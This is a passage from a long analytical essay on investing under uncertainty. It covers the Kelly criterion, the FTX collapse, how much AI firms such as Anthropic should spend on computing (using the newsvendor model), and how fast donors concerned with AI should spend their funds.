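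In Tetlock's 1997 forecasts of nuclear war, for example, specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, while other forecasters put it at 13%. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help us choose between them. History doesn't settle the matter either, because even if the true risk had been as high as 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without such an attack.

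The usual reply is that a funder that rejects a grant because its distant effects are unknowable is still making a judgement about them, since it is acting as if they were too small to change the decision. Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue that giving forecasting records no weight means being certain that the past is no longer a guide.

This reply shows that a funder has to decide somehow, but not that any particular number is right. Calculating the probability at which the decision changes is often more useful. Project L in the first section, which paid $200m in ten years, needed about an 11% chance of success to be worth funding. If every reasonable estimate is above 20%, the company can go ahead without agreeing on one. The campaign to speed up economic growth needed a chance of about 1 in 12,000 to break even. If informed people's estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000,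 expected return can't settle whether to fund it.

The funder could then pay for a small first stage that might narrow the range, or give the money to something it understands better. The objection seems right about such cases, but the difficulty comes from how little the funder knows, not from how long it must wait for results. An unprecedented technology that arrives next year can be just as hard to assess, whereas some forecasts hold up over decades. In 1980, demographers predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only about 3% too high.

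### Why a good bet can still ruin the investor

Maximising expected money isn't safe even with perfect estimates. Suppose an investor can make ten bets in a row, each with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time multiplies the investor's money by an average of 1.2 per bet (0.6 × 2), or about 6.2 over ten bets (1.2^10). But a single loss leaves the investor with nothing. The chance of winning all ten bets, and ending with 1,024 times the original sum, is about 0.6% (0.6^10).

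Ruin is a loss so large that the investor can't make further investments. A company that runs twenty small projects side by side can use the successes to pay for the failures, but an investor who puts everything into one project after another has no money left after the first failure. A company can also be ruined if it runs out of cash before a distant payoff arrives, a risk that Anthropic's leaders have raised about buying too much computing power.

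The investor can avoid ruin by staking only a fraction of their money each time. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 which fraction makes money grow fastest in the long run. If the investor stakes a fraction f, a win multiplies their money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets, about 60% are wins, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is:

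g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

Growth is highest where a slightly larger stake would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

0.6 / (1 + f) = 0.4 / (1 − f), so f = 0.2

The Kelly stake is therefore 20% of the money the investor has before each bet. The table shows what happens to $100 after ten bets. The median result has six wins and four losses.

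| Stake on each bet | Average result | Median result | Chance of ending with less than $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 | 37% |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | 37% |
| 40% | $216 | $98 | 62% |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | 99.4% |

Raising the stake above 20% increases the average but reduces the median. At stakes above about 39%, the investor's money shrinks in the long run, even though each bet has a positive expected return.

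For a bet that pays b dollars of profit per dollar staked and succeeds with probability p, the Kelly stake is p − (1 − p)/b. Project L cost $10m and had a 15% chance of a payoff worth about $92.6m today, so b is about 8.3 and the stake is 4.7% of the company's capital. If the company can safely earn 8% elsewhere, it should have about $212m before it puts $10m into L. A company with only $10m would have the same expected return, but an 85% chance of losing everything.

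### What critics dispute about the Kelly rule

Over a long enough series of bets, someone who follows the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction. The economist Paul Samuelson accepted this but denied that it makes the rule right for everyone. The rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, so it suits someone who values every doubling of wealth equally. An investor who valued every dollar equally would prefer the $619 average to the $148 one, however unlikely they were to receive it. A more cautious investor than the one the rule suits would stake less than 20%.

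Samuelson was right about the mathematics. Investors who use the rule still have to decide how much different outcomes matter, but it does show those who want steady long-run growth how quickly large stakes defeat that aim.

The Kelly rule can also be uncomfortable to follow. In this example, the investor has a 40–50% chance of losing at least half the original sum at some point. Staking 10% instead of 20% lowers the growth rate by only about a quarter and makes such losses much less likely, so many investors who use the rule stake less than the full Kelly amount.

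Errors in the probabilities are a further reason for caution. Suppose the investor believes the chance of winning is 60% but it is 55%. The correct stake is then 10%, and staking 20% makes long-run growth almost exactly zero. An investor who chooses the best-looking of many bets is likely to overestimate its chances this way because of the optimizer's curse. They should correct the estimate before deciding how much to stake.

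### Should donors be less afraid of losing?

A second million dollars usually improves a person's life less than the first, so it makes sense for individuals to avoid large gambles with their own money. Some people argue that donors have less reason for caution. If others already spend $1bn on a cause, another $1m hardly changes how much good the next dollar does. On this view, a donor with $1m should maximise the expected amount they can give, because losing it all would hurt the cause about as much as doubling it would help.

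The Kelly rule shows how this argument weakens as a donor provides more of a cause's money. Suppose the good a cause achieves rises with the logarithm of all the money available to it, and the total is $1bn. For the same 60% bet, the best stake is 20% of the total, or $200m, no matter who places it. A donor with $1m can then stake all of it. A donor with $500m should stake $200m, which is 40% of their money. A donor who provides the whole $1bn should stake 20%, as an individual investor would.

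This calculation assumes that other donors aren't making the same bet. Suppose a hundred donors have $10m each, and each stakes everything on a separate bet with a 60% chance of success. Together they will almost always end up with $1bn to $1.4bn. If they all bet on the same event, they have a 40% chance of losing everything, even though each donor is small. Donors whose fortunes come from one industry, such as foundations that hold shares in AI companies, should consider the cause's total exposure and not only their own.

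Large funders' behaviour suggests that losses matter to them. Coefficient Giving nearly doubled its funding bar after its assets fell, though partly because it had found better grants. Suppose a funder's last dollar achieves 2,000x after a loss and 1,000x after an equal gain. An even-money bet would then need a two-thirds chance of success to break even.

Donors can have other reasons for caution. A charity that hires staff because of a promised grant may have to lay them off if the money doesn't arrive, and receiving twice as much another year can't undo that damage. The damage grows with the donor's share of the charity's budget.

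### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away most of his fortune, took the argument for risk-taking unusually far. He wrote on Twitter in 2020 that he would stake more than the Kelly rule suggests on some bets, because he valued money closer to linearly than logarithmically. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. When Cowen objected that this would end in nothing, he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

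After ten rounds of Cowen's game, the expected value of the world would be 22% higher, but the chance that anything was left would be 0.1%. Bankman-Fried's position is consistent, because someone who cares only about expected value should accept every round. Many people would take this conclusion as a reason to reject the assumption that additional value matters just as much however much there already is.

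FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw money that it had passed to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Staff at the FTX Future Fund, which had committed more than $130m in grants and investments, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to keep many of its promises. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

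The collapse doesn't refute the case for taking risks with donations, because a bet with good odds can still lose, and one outcome is weak evidence of what the odds were. Bankman-Fried was also gambling with his customers' money, and the argument from scale only justifies donors risking their own.

But the argument from scale fitted his situation badly even before the collapse. He was one of the largest donors to some of the small causes he supported, so losing his money would have greatly reduced what they could do. Most of his wealth also depended on the cryptocurrency market, so a single fall could wipe out much of it.

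Bankruptcy also ended his chance to benefit from the investments that did well. FTX and Alameda had bought a stake in Anthropic for about $500m. The administrators, who had to raise cash for creditors, sold it in 2024 for about $1.3bn. By September 2025, investors valued Anthropic at roughly ten times the valuation implied by that sale.

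## How much companies should spend on AI

Companies that build data centres for AI have to commit billions of dollars before they know how much computing their customers will want. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210bn on capital projects, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined forecasts for the whole year at $720–740bn, and Amazon and Google have told investors to expect more in 2027. The market researcher TrendForce expects a broader group of nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, to spend $957bn in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and over $1.5tn in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

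Capital spending leaves out computing that companies rent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent only $482m on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had also signed leases worth $321.4bn that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). But adding companies' rent to their capital spending would count some data centres twice, because one company builds what another rents.

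### What the money buys

Most of this spending may go on equipment that ages quickly, which would make it less of a long-term investment. About 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, which last seven to forty years.

A delay in demand costs a company much more when the asset is short-lived. The table shows how much each $100 of spending must earn per year to break even at an 8% discount rate.

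| Asset | Income starts after one year | Income starts a year late | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that last 6 years | $21.60 | $27.10 | 25% |
| Building that lasts 40 years | $8.40 | $9.10 | 8% |

Servers' short lives also limit how much distant revenue can justify spending on them today. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that its cloud business could reach $1tn in yearly revenue within five to ten years. If Amazon's servers last about as long as Google's, the ones it bought in 2026 will be near the end of their lives by 2032. If revenue reaches $1tn in 2036, Amazon will earn it mostly with servers it hasn't bought yet, and the 2026 servers will have to pay for themselves before then.

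Chips may last longer than companies assume. In The Information's *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, an executive at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, says older Nvidia chips still earn strong returns well past their expected lives. Chips that earned steadily for nine years would need to bring in only $16 a year per $100 spent to break even. But the article is sponsored content, and CoreWeave benefits if lenders believe chips last.

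Companies also have to order computing and electricity long before they can sell the services that use them. Anthropic usually buys computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Electricity can take longer. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for a new gas turbine at five to seven years. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so the company may have to lease chips three more times to keep using the power. A single AI project therefore involves several time horizons, and a company needs a separate demand forecast for each.

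### How much computing to order

A company that orders too little computing turns customers away, and one that orders too much pays for machines nobody uses. The best order size depends on how these losses compare. Let Cu be the profit the company loses on each unit it falls short, Co its loss on each unused unit, and F(q) the probability that demand will be at most q units.

A company that has already ordered q units should order another if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. There is a probability of 1 − F(q) that customers will want the extra unit, in which case the company gains Cu. Otherwise it loses Co. It should stop when the two sides balance:

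Cu × (1 − F(q)) = Co × F(q), so F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The formula gives the percentile of demand that the company should be able to serve.

Suppose the company loses every dollar it spends on unused computing, so Co is 1. If it can cover any shortage by renting computing at short notice for 60% more, each dollar of shortage costs it an extra 60 cents. Cu is then 0.6, and the company should order enough for the 37.5th percentile of demand (0.6 / 1.6). If nobody has computing to rent, and each dollar of it would have brought in $3 of revenue, the company loses $2 of profit per dollar of shortage. Cu is then 2, and the company should order enough for the 67th percentile (2 / 3).

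The difference can be large when demand is uncertain. Suppose a company thinks demand is equally likely to be above or below $100bn, with about a two-thirds chance of falling between $50bn and $200bn. If demand follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the company should order about $80bn of computing in the first case and $135bn in the second. Two companies with the same forecast for AI can therefore be right to spend very different amounts. Neither should order the average demand, which is about $127bn because of the small chance of very high demand.

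The formula counts every unused dollar as an equal loss. This is reasonable for a company that can absorb the total loss, but not for one that the loss would bankrupt, because a bankrupt company also loses all its future profits.

### Amodei's case for holding back

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had a "hunch" that AI would match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if Amodei believed that.

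Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the revenue would arrive. Customers have to get legal approval, change their security settings and rewrite old software before they can use a new model widely. Even a cure for a disease has to be tested in trials and manufactured. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly as many as five.

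Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100m in 2023, $1bn in 2024 and $9–10bn in 2025, or about tenfold a year. At that pace it would reach $100bn a year by the end of 2026 and $1tn by the end of 2027. To be ready for that growth, Anthropic would have to order $1tn of computing a year well in advance, and Amodei put the full commitment at $5tn over five years. If revenue came to only $800bn, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

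His $800bn example is less convincing than his other two. A company with $800bn of revenue and very fast growth might well persuade investors to cover a $200bn gap for a year. But if growth came a year late, Anthropic would have $100bn of revenue against $1tn of costs, and if revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would have $250bn. No investor could be expected to fill either of those gaps.

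So Amodei chose to buy enough computing power for "pretty strong" growth, but not for another two years of tenfold annual growth, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away. He thought some rivals hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool. He also argued that Anthropic could take more risk than some other companies, because its business customers were less fickle than consumers and its profit margins left room for error.

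Amodei also described profit in this industry as largely the result of forecasting errors. In his simplified example, a company spends $100bn a year on computing. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150bn, and half to train new models, so it makes $50bn. If demand is higher than expected, the company shifts computing from research to customers and profits rise. If demand is lower, the company loses money but has more computing for research. Computing that customers don't use therefore isn't a complete loss, which lowers Co and justifies a somewhat larger order.

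### What happened to Anthropic

The table compares Anthropic's reported run rate, which is roughly its latest month of sales multiplied by twelve, with steady tenfold growth from the end of 2025. The figures up to July come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, and the October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

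| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Tenfold yearly growth from $9bn |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9bn | $9bn |
| May 2026 | $47bn | $23bn |
| End of July 2026 | $65bn | $34bn |
| End of October 2026 | $81bn | $61bn |

Amodei guessed in February that revenue growth would slow somewhat during the year, but revenue grew faster than he expected. Most of the unexpected growth came before the summer. Between July and October the run rate rose by 25%, equivalent to 2.4-fold growth over a year. At that pace, it would reach about $226bn by the end of 2027. To reach $1tn by then, it would have to grow more than twelvefold in fourteen months. Amodei's decision not to order $1tn of computing looks right so far, even though the forecast behind that order was too low for most of 2026.

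Ordering too little computing in advance can also be expensive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0bn of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter. Anthropic told investors that this cost "significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. Its spending on computing rose by 77% from the previous quarter, to $9.9bn, while revenue rose by 47%, to $17.0bn. It made an operating loss of $567m, which it blamed mainly on the short-term computing and on $2.0bn of charges for matching employees' donations.

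If the short-term computing cost 60% more, the same amount under long-term contracts would have cost about $3.1bn. Ordering too little would then have cost Anthropic an extra $1.9bn, or 11% of its quarterly revenue. That is expensive, but a company can survive it. The extra computing also let Anthropic serve customers it would otherwise have turned away, so the shortage cost it much less than losing those sales would have.

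Anthropic has since committed itself to far more, with purchase commitments and leases that now total $900.9bn. It expects to incur $451.6bn of this by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the computing. Its customers have made much weaker commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, explains that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can leave with little or no notice.

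Whether Anthropic's spending commitments could bankrupt it depends on how far growth falls short of expectations. The company has $131bn on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If revenue stayed at $81bn a year until the end of 2030, revenue and cash would total about $475bn. That would just cover the $452bn of commitments but leave too little for staff and other expenses. If revenue fell by half, the company would be about $150bn short of its commitments, before paying staff. These estimates exclude the money it raised by selling shares in November. They also assume it must pay for all its commitments, although about $214bn of them depend on conditions or include a right to cancel.

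Anthropic also keeps the option to wait on some of its chips, the part of a project that loses value fastest. It secures data-centre space early, because buildings and power take years, but postpones some chip orders until its needs "are more certain". A company that planned a $10bn project this way, and split its spending as Google does, would commit about $3.5bn at first and could still cancel the other $6.5bn if demand disappointed.

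EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) describes a more alarming calculation by the Financial Times, which treats Anthropic's compute commitments as about $1tn of invested capital. A 20% return after tax would be $200bn a year. To earn that with a 17% tax rate and a 40% operating margin, Anthropic would need revenue of about $602bn a year.

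The $602bn figure seems too high, because most of the $1tn is rent and other payments spread over almost twenty years, not money that investors must provide now. The operating margin also accounts for each year's computing costs, so requiring a 20% return on the same payments counts much of the cost twice. A simpler test is to assume that computing costs stay at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter. The commitments due by 2030 average $106bn a year, so revenue would have to average about $183bn a year. That is more than twice the current run rate but less than a third of $602bn.

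### Is underinvesting the greater risk?

Leaders of larger companies have argued that spending too little is more dangerous than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was riskier.

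In October 2026, Amazon's Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but that Amazon didn't have that option. He added, "We can fund this plan." Meta acknowledged that its Muse AI system is very expensive to run, and said it expects to make the system more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Pichai's argument makes sense for a company whose demand is growing and which can afford to wait. If such a company orders too many chips but demand catches up after a year, the extra chips lose their first year of income, which is about 20% of their value in the earlier example. Co is then 0.2 instead of 1. If Cu is still 0.6, the company should order enough to meet the 75th percentile of demand. Under the earlier forecast, that is about $160bn, twice the $80bn it should order if unused computing is a complete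 loss.

Google can also use spare servers for its search engine or YouTube, and a large company that buys too much this year can order less next year. The argument is weaker for companies whose main business is renting out AI chips bought with borrowed money. They have few other uses for the chips, and lenders may not wait a year. The argument fails for every company if demand levels off, because the chips could then stay idle until they are obsolete. They would also be hard to resell, since rivals would have spare chips too.

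A race between companies can make underinvesting look dangerous even when the industry is building too much. Suppose two rivals can each spend $100bn on extra capacity. If only one does, it takes customers worth $150bn in profit from the other, but if both do, neither takes any customers from the other. The table shows the result for one of them.

| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
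| Company doesn't build | $0 | −$150bn |
| Company builds | +$50bn | −$100bn |

Building leaves the company $50bn better off than not building, whatever its rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both build and each loses $100bn. Each would be right that underinvesting was the greater risk, but their shareholders would have been better off if neither had built. Customers may gain from lower prices, but someone who owned both companies would lose $200bn.

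Patel raised the AI race with Amodei, who doubted that buying $1tn of computing a year would bring much more benefit than buying $300bn. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1tn. Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. That possibility is a good reason for a smaller company not to match every rival's spending, though it is less reassuring if the rival is Google, which has other profitable businesses.

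Extra capacity can also bring in new business. In the example, if each company's new capacity earned more than $100bn in profit from new customers, both would gain even though neither took customers from the other. Evidence suggests the shortage in 2026 was real. Anthropic paid a premium for $5.0bn of computing in one quarter, and Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5bn because outside suppliers were late, not because it wanted less.

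However, some of this demand depends on the cloud companies' own money. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all made large investments in Anthropic, which pays them for computing. If businesses stopped paying for Claude, the cloud companies could lose a customer and the value of their shares in Anthropic at the same time. A cloud company deciding whether it can afford idle data centres should include both losses.

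Competition also affects how much capacity companies add as prices fall. Crosier and colleagues model an electricity company that wants to maximise its revenue. Each new plant lowers the price that its existing plants receive, so the company may stop building even while demand is growing. New data centres could similarly reduce the price of computing. When several companies compete, the one that builds shares that loss with its rivals, so it has a reason to build more than a single owner would. If power companies limit construction while AI companies compete to build data centres, the AI companies could be left with chips they can't run.

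### Estimated and measured returns

The most detailed estimates of the return on AI computing come from Morgan Stanley and give yearly after-tax profit as a share of the money invested. *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, by 李 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports these estimates.

| Business | Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Return on invested capital |
|---|---|---|
| AI company that rents its computing | $40.5bn | About 25% |
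| Cloud company that rents out chips | $23bn | About 31% |
| AI company with its own data centres | $30.4bn | Up to 46% |

All three estimates are far above the cost of capital for American internet software companies, which was 10.66% in January. But they start from a figure for revenue per gigawatt, so they depend on customers wanting the capacity at a good price.

The 46% return is based on an after-tax profit of $17.9bn per gigawatt, which implies an investment of about $39bn. If costs stayed the same and the tax rate were 20%, the return would fall to about 25% with a third less revenue, and to about 15% with half the revenue. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has estimated that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50bn. At that cost and with half the revenue, the return would be at most about 11%. The investment would still be good if revenue were moderately lower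 than expected, but a large fall in prices could remove almost all the gain.

The companies' cash flow shows how much they are spending, but not yet whether it will pay off, because any company that grows quickly has to pay for capacity before it earns from it. Over the year to September 2026, the four largest spenders had $62bn of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending), down from $209bn a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026) reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

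Morgan Stanley is more optimistic. It expects the four companies' operating cash flow to rise from $739bn in 2026 to $1.23tn in 2028, and their need for new debt to fall from $238bn to $90bn. It also expects data-centre spending to reach $1.64tn in 2028. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, because spending would then exceed operating cash flow by about $410bn. If the companies borrowed only $90bn, most of the rest would have to come from leases, savings or new shares.

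When companies borrow to invest in AI, disappointing results can also hurt lenders and markets. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". This risk gives a company with a lot of debt another reason to order less than the formula suggests, though it doesn't imply that the expected return is low.

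The builders' returns depend on whether AI is worth its price to the companies that buy it. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 37% of companies saw any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Morgan Stanley found that about 25% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, could quantify their gains from generative AI in the second quarter, up from 14% a year before. Neither figure measures how much companies gain, so the 37% in McKinsey's survey could be earning far more from AI than in 2025, even though the share hasn't changed.

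Anthropic's sales offer some indirect evidence of what AI is worth to its customers. Many of them can leave at any time, so they probably wouldn't keep spending so much if they thought they were getting nothing for it. But some may still be experimenting, and managers can be wrong about what a tool is worth. Customers' freedom to leave also makes today's revenue a less reliable guide to what they will pay when the new data centres open.

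### What else the money could do

A good return on AI doesn't justify the spending if the same money could earn more in another use, such as buying back the company's own shares. A buyback at a fair price has a net present value (NPV) of about zero, because shareholders can invest the money elsewhere. AI spending is better than such a buyback if its expected return is above the cost of capital. A buyback's NPV is lower if the shares are overpriced and higher if they are underpriced.

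Paying off debt earns a guaranteed return equal to the interest saved. This is only about 4% after tax for a typical large American company, but it can be much higher for an AI company. Broadcom has agreed to finance Anthropic's chip rent with up to $42bn of notes at 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so each dollar borrowed becomes a debt of $1.54 after five years. If Morgan Stanley's estimate of a 25% return on rented computing is about right, borrowing at 9% is worthwhile on average. But this comparison leaves out a benefit of having less debt, which is that a company with spare cash after a crash could buy chips and data centres cheaply.

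The four largest spenders plan capital spending for 2026 about equal to the operating cash flow that Morgan Stanley expects them to generate, so they would have to fund any buybacks or dividends from savings or borrowing. For these companies, the practical alternative to building another data centre is increasingly to borrow less.

An AI company also has to divide its money between research and other uses. In Amodei's example, a company that spends $50bn a year on computing for research could raise that to $70bn and train its next model with 1.4 times as much computing. Amodei thinks models improve with the logarithm of the computing used, so the same improvement would have cost an extra $4bn when the company was spending $10bn. He suggests that the extra $20bn might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers.

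The return on the last dollar matters for a company's total AI spending, as it does for grants and drug projects. A company that earns an average of 30% a year on its AI spending could still earn less than its cost of capital on the last $20bn.

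## When donors concerned with AI should spend

Donors who want advanced AI to turn out well can spend their money now, or invest it and have more to spend later. Many own shares in AI companies whose value has grown very quickly, which is a reason to wait. But advanced AI may arrive before they have spent the money. In 2026, people who agreed that AI could soon transform the world gave large donors opposite advice about when to spend.

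### A rule for giving now or later

Waiting a year does more good than giving now if:

(1 + r)(1 − h)g > 1

Here r is the investment return over the year, and h is the chance that the donor loses the money or the opportunity to use it. g is the good a dollar will do next year divided by the good it does now, so if g is 0.7, a dollar will do 70% as much good next year.

With r = 50%, h = 5% and g = 0.7, the product is 0.9975, so waiting makes almost no difference. The table keeps h at 5% and shows how good next year's opportunities must be for waiting to be better.

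| Investment return | Waiting is better if g is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.53 |

The value of g falls if other donors fund the best projects in the meantime, or if a project needed that year to hire staff and learn. It rises if the donor finds out which projects work, or if AI makes research cheaper. The chance that AI arrives too soon for the money to matter belongs in h.

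Putting the average values of r and g into the rule can give the wrong answer, because r and g may be correlated. Suppose a boom and a slump in AI shares are equally likely. In a boom, the donor's shares triple, but so do other people's, and g falls to 0.3. In a slump, the shares halve and g rises to 1.2. On average, the donor has 1.75 times as much money and g is 0.75. Ignoring h, the rule gives 1.31 and favours waiting. But the donor's money would do 0.9 times as much good in the boom as it would now (3 × 0.3) and 0.6 times as much in the slump (0.5 × 1.2). The average is 0.75, so the donor should give now.

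But AI shares could also pay off just when donors most need the money, if a boom in those shares means that the technology is advancing faster and safety work is more urgent.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for patient philanthropy, in which a donor invests for decades or longer before spending most of the money. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes his models as assuming constant interest rates, diminishing returns to spending and a low discount rate that allows for threats to humanity's survival.

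Market interest rates partly reflect savers' impatience. A donor who cares equally about people at every date doesn't share that impatience but still earns the interest. At a real return of 5%, $1 grows to about $132 in a century, or about $80 on average if there is a 0.5% chance each year of losing everything. By this argument, the donor should wait unless a dollar spent in a hundred years will do less than an eightieth as much good as one spent today.

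Because returns to spending diminish, even a patient donor should spend something each year. In the simplest case, the good done in a year rises with the logarithm of that year's spending. The donor should then spend a share of the fund equal to the discount rate each year, whatever the investment return. At a discount rate of 0.5%, that is 0.5% of the fund a year.

Short AI timelines change this result, but the reasoning is the same. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI makes further donations useless, the donor has to add that 10% to the discount rate and should spend about 10% of the fund a year. The case for patience therefore depends on long timelines.

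### Models of spending on AI safety

Cook and Corlouer tried to work out a spending schedule specifically for AI safety. They published their model in October 2022 and named FTX's foundation as a crucial funder. FTX went bankrupt a few weeks later. The model's numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but its structure shows what such a schedule depends on.

The model has a single funder with $4bn, which grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% a year after ten years. Each year the funder can spend on AI safety research or on influence over the companies that develop AI. Both raise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans at most tasks, goes well. That chance depends on how much research and influence the funder has built up when AGI arrives. It follows an S-shaped curve, so early progress adds little, later progress adds a lot, and then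 the gains shrink again.

The table gives the share of the fund that Cook and Corlouer thought best to spend each year until 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | AGI expected by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that funders were actually spending 3% at most. The S-shaped curve probably explains why the hard problem has both the highest and the lowest spending rates. With AGI expected by 2030, the funder has to spend fast to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve. With twenty more years, it does better to save until it can afford to get there.

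The spending schedule mattered much more when timelines were short. Compared with spending 4% of the fund every year, the best schedule improved the model's measure of success by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty and AGI expected by 2030. The improvement was under 2% for a hard problem and AGI expected by 2050.

Trammell thought the work was on the right track for a funder who controls all the money for AI safety. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other donors will respond, and the resulting game soon becomes too complicated to solve. Cook replied that donors concerned with AI risk share a goal and could be treated as a single donor. That was a fair approximation in 2022, when a few allied funders provided most of the money, but it is much less accurate now that the OpenAI Foundation has assets about forty times the $4bn in the model.

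Trammell also found errors he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the model lets funders spend quickly after a "fire alarm", a warning that AGI is about to arrive, but the calculated value of that spending changed depending on whether the user entered money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook answered that the main results assumed no spending after the alarm. The model is therefore weakest on how much money to keep for the last moment, a question donors argued about in 2026.

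In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) uses a much simpler model to decide how to give away his savings from a technology start-up. He wasn't sure whether the compounding effects that early donations can have matter more than the better information available later, so he decided to give equal amounts each year until AI makes his money irrelevant. If that were certain to happen in five years, he would give 20% of the original fund each year, and if it were certain to happen in ten, 10%. If the two dates were equally likely, he would give 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a realistic spread of dates and a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

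In Dickens's earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate also rose as timelines shortened, but it never exceeded 5% a year, even with AGI expected within a decade. If AGI was a century away, the best plan was to spend nothing for the first fifty years. Much of the gap between this 5% and Cook and Corlouer's 35% probably comes from how the models value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer counted only the chance that AGI goes well, so money left over was worthless. Dickens assumed that donors could still do good with it afterwards. In a draft of the model without that assumption, the best plan was to spend much more each decade, and sometimes everything at once.

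Dickens's 2026 model leaves out investment returns, and a commenter objected that funds specialising in AI might return 50–100% a year. The commenter argued that AI, robotics and computer chips make up about 3% of the world's capital and could grow to be most of it within a decade, a gain of about thirtyfold. A gain of that size works out to about 40% a year, which is below the commenter's range. Existing shareholders would also get less than the full gain if companies issued new shares to fund some of the growth.

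Dickens assumes returns of 5% a year after inflation. He argues that everyone can see how well AI shares have done, so their price should already reflect it. He adds that shares which beat the market for three to five years have tended to do worse afterwards. This is a good argument against extrapolating past returns. Investors could still be underestimating AI, but a donor who plans on returns of 50% a year needs a reason to believe they are.

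### Which timelines to plan for

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, disputes the view that donors should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives very soon. People who hold this view argue that the danger is greater in that case and that fewer people are preparing for it. The note compares how much good a given effort would do if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, by 2035 or by 2045.

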